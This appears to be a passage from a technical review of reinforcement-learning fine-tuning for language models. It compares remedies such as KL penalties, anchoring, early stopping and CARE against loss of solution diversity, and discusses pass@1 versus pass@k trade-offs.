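Less selective remedies did worse in single runs. A KL penalty on every problem gave 23.8% with one attempt and 70.3% with 256, and an entropy bonus gave 22.9% and 70.8%. Leaving the protected problems out of training gave 26.7% and 70.5%, so anchoring helped by more than just avoiding harmful updates.

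In a separate analysis of 3,000 problems, Zhou counted the rarely solved problems that the base model could solve but the trained model could not, and found 654 after GRPO and 91 with anchoring. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's aggregate results, which list only 201 and 73 losses, respectively, across problems of all kinds. The pass@k results are therefore better evidence for the method.

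Drawing from the base model adds about 1% to the number of generated answers. A larger drawback is that the model cannot learn directly from the problems the test protects, which are about 70% of the total and include many that the base model cannot solve at all. The test is also noisy. About a third of the time (34%), it classifies a problem with a 5% success rate as safe to train on. Because the penalty uses samples from the current model, it can prevent a rare solution from disappearing but cannot restore one that is already gone.

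### Stopping before the collapse

Sometimes the damage comes so quickly that the step at which training stops matters more than the number of rounds. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes training Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded programs for passing their tests. In one long run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. KL penalties did not prevent such collapses in shorter runs.

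Going back to an earlier checkpoint can help if the model had not deteriorated too far by then. After 20 more steps, the pass rate was 81% when training resumed from the step-50 checkpoint and zero when it resumed from the step-150 checkpoint.

Lin then trained models in ten consecutive stages of up to 20 steps each. Under the early-stopping rule, each stage starts from the previous stage's best checkpoint and runs for three more steps than the previous stage took to peak, with a minimum of eight. In another method, CARE, the size of the drop from a stage's peak determines whether to return to the peak checkpoint and shorten the next stage. The table shows pass@1 after the last stage, averaged over three to five runs.

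| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| GRPO alone | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | not tested | 17.0% |

Lin writes in places that early stopping is best at both model sizes, but CARE has the higher average at 3B. At 7B, early stopping nearly doubled REINFORCE's final score. GRPO did almost as well without early stopping, although its pass rate fell by about 17 points from the peak to the end of a typical stage. Adding early stopping to GRPO improved two runs by 2.7 and 3.7 points. A third run did well for nine stages but ended the tenth at zero, which pulled the combination's average below that of GRPO alone.

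Simply returning to the best checkpoint had mixed results. With this method, the 7B model finished one ten-stage run at 25.9%, but a three-stage test on Python problems ended at 0.4%, against 24.2% for ordinary training. Lin reports 25.0% for the untrained 7B model, so most of these interventions limited the damage without producing a lasting gain.

Lin attributes the collapse to a loss of diverse solutions, but these runs measured only accuracy, not diversity. Zhou's experiment gives more direct evidence that stopping early preserves coverage. A GRPO run stopped at step 300 had the same pass@1 as one that continued to step 1,000, but a higher pass@256 (70.2% versus 68.4%). Stopping early also saves computation, but choosing when to stop requires a reliable check throughout training.

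### When narrowing is wanted

Narrowing is useful when a question has one right answer and the model already favours it. Zhou considers an extreme case in which training leaves a model either always right or always wrong on a problem. If the base model's success rate is $w$, the change in pass@k is

$$+(1-w)^k \text{ if it settles on right answers},\qquad -\big[1-(1-w)^k\big] \text{ if it settles on wrong ones}.$$

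If training makes a model always give the right answer to a problem it used to solve 70% of the time, pass@1 on that problem rises by 30 points. If training makes it always give a wrong answer to a problem it used to solve 1% of the time, pass@1 falls by only one point, but pass@256 falls by 92. The drop in pass@256 matters when a test suite or proof checker can pick out a correct attempt, but much less to someone who sees a single answer and cannot check it.

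Narrowing can do harm even when only one answer is right, if the model is uncertain. A user can judge how far to trust the likelier answer from a calibrated 60/40 split, but not from a model that always gives that answer.

Open-ended tasks, such as writing stories and proposing research ideas, have many good answers, so a model is more useful for them if its answers vary. Gurung and colleagues also had models plan the next passage of a book, and counted a plan as good if it made the real passage at least 15% more predictable. With 32 attempts, the base model produced a good plan for 1.97% of passages. Training on ordinary samples raised this to 2.08%, while training on plans from listed approaches raised it to 4.08%.

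Even for arithmetic, varied worked solutions are useful during self-training because later rounds learn from them. A developer who wants more predictable answers from the finished model can lower its sampling temperature, which, unlike training, is easy to undo.
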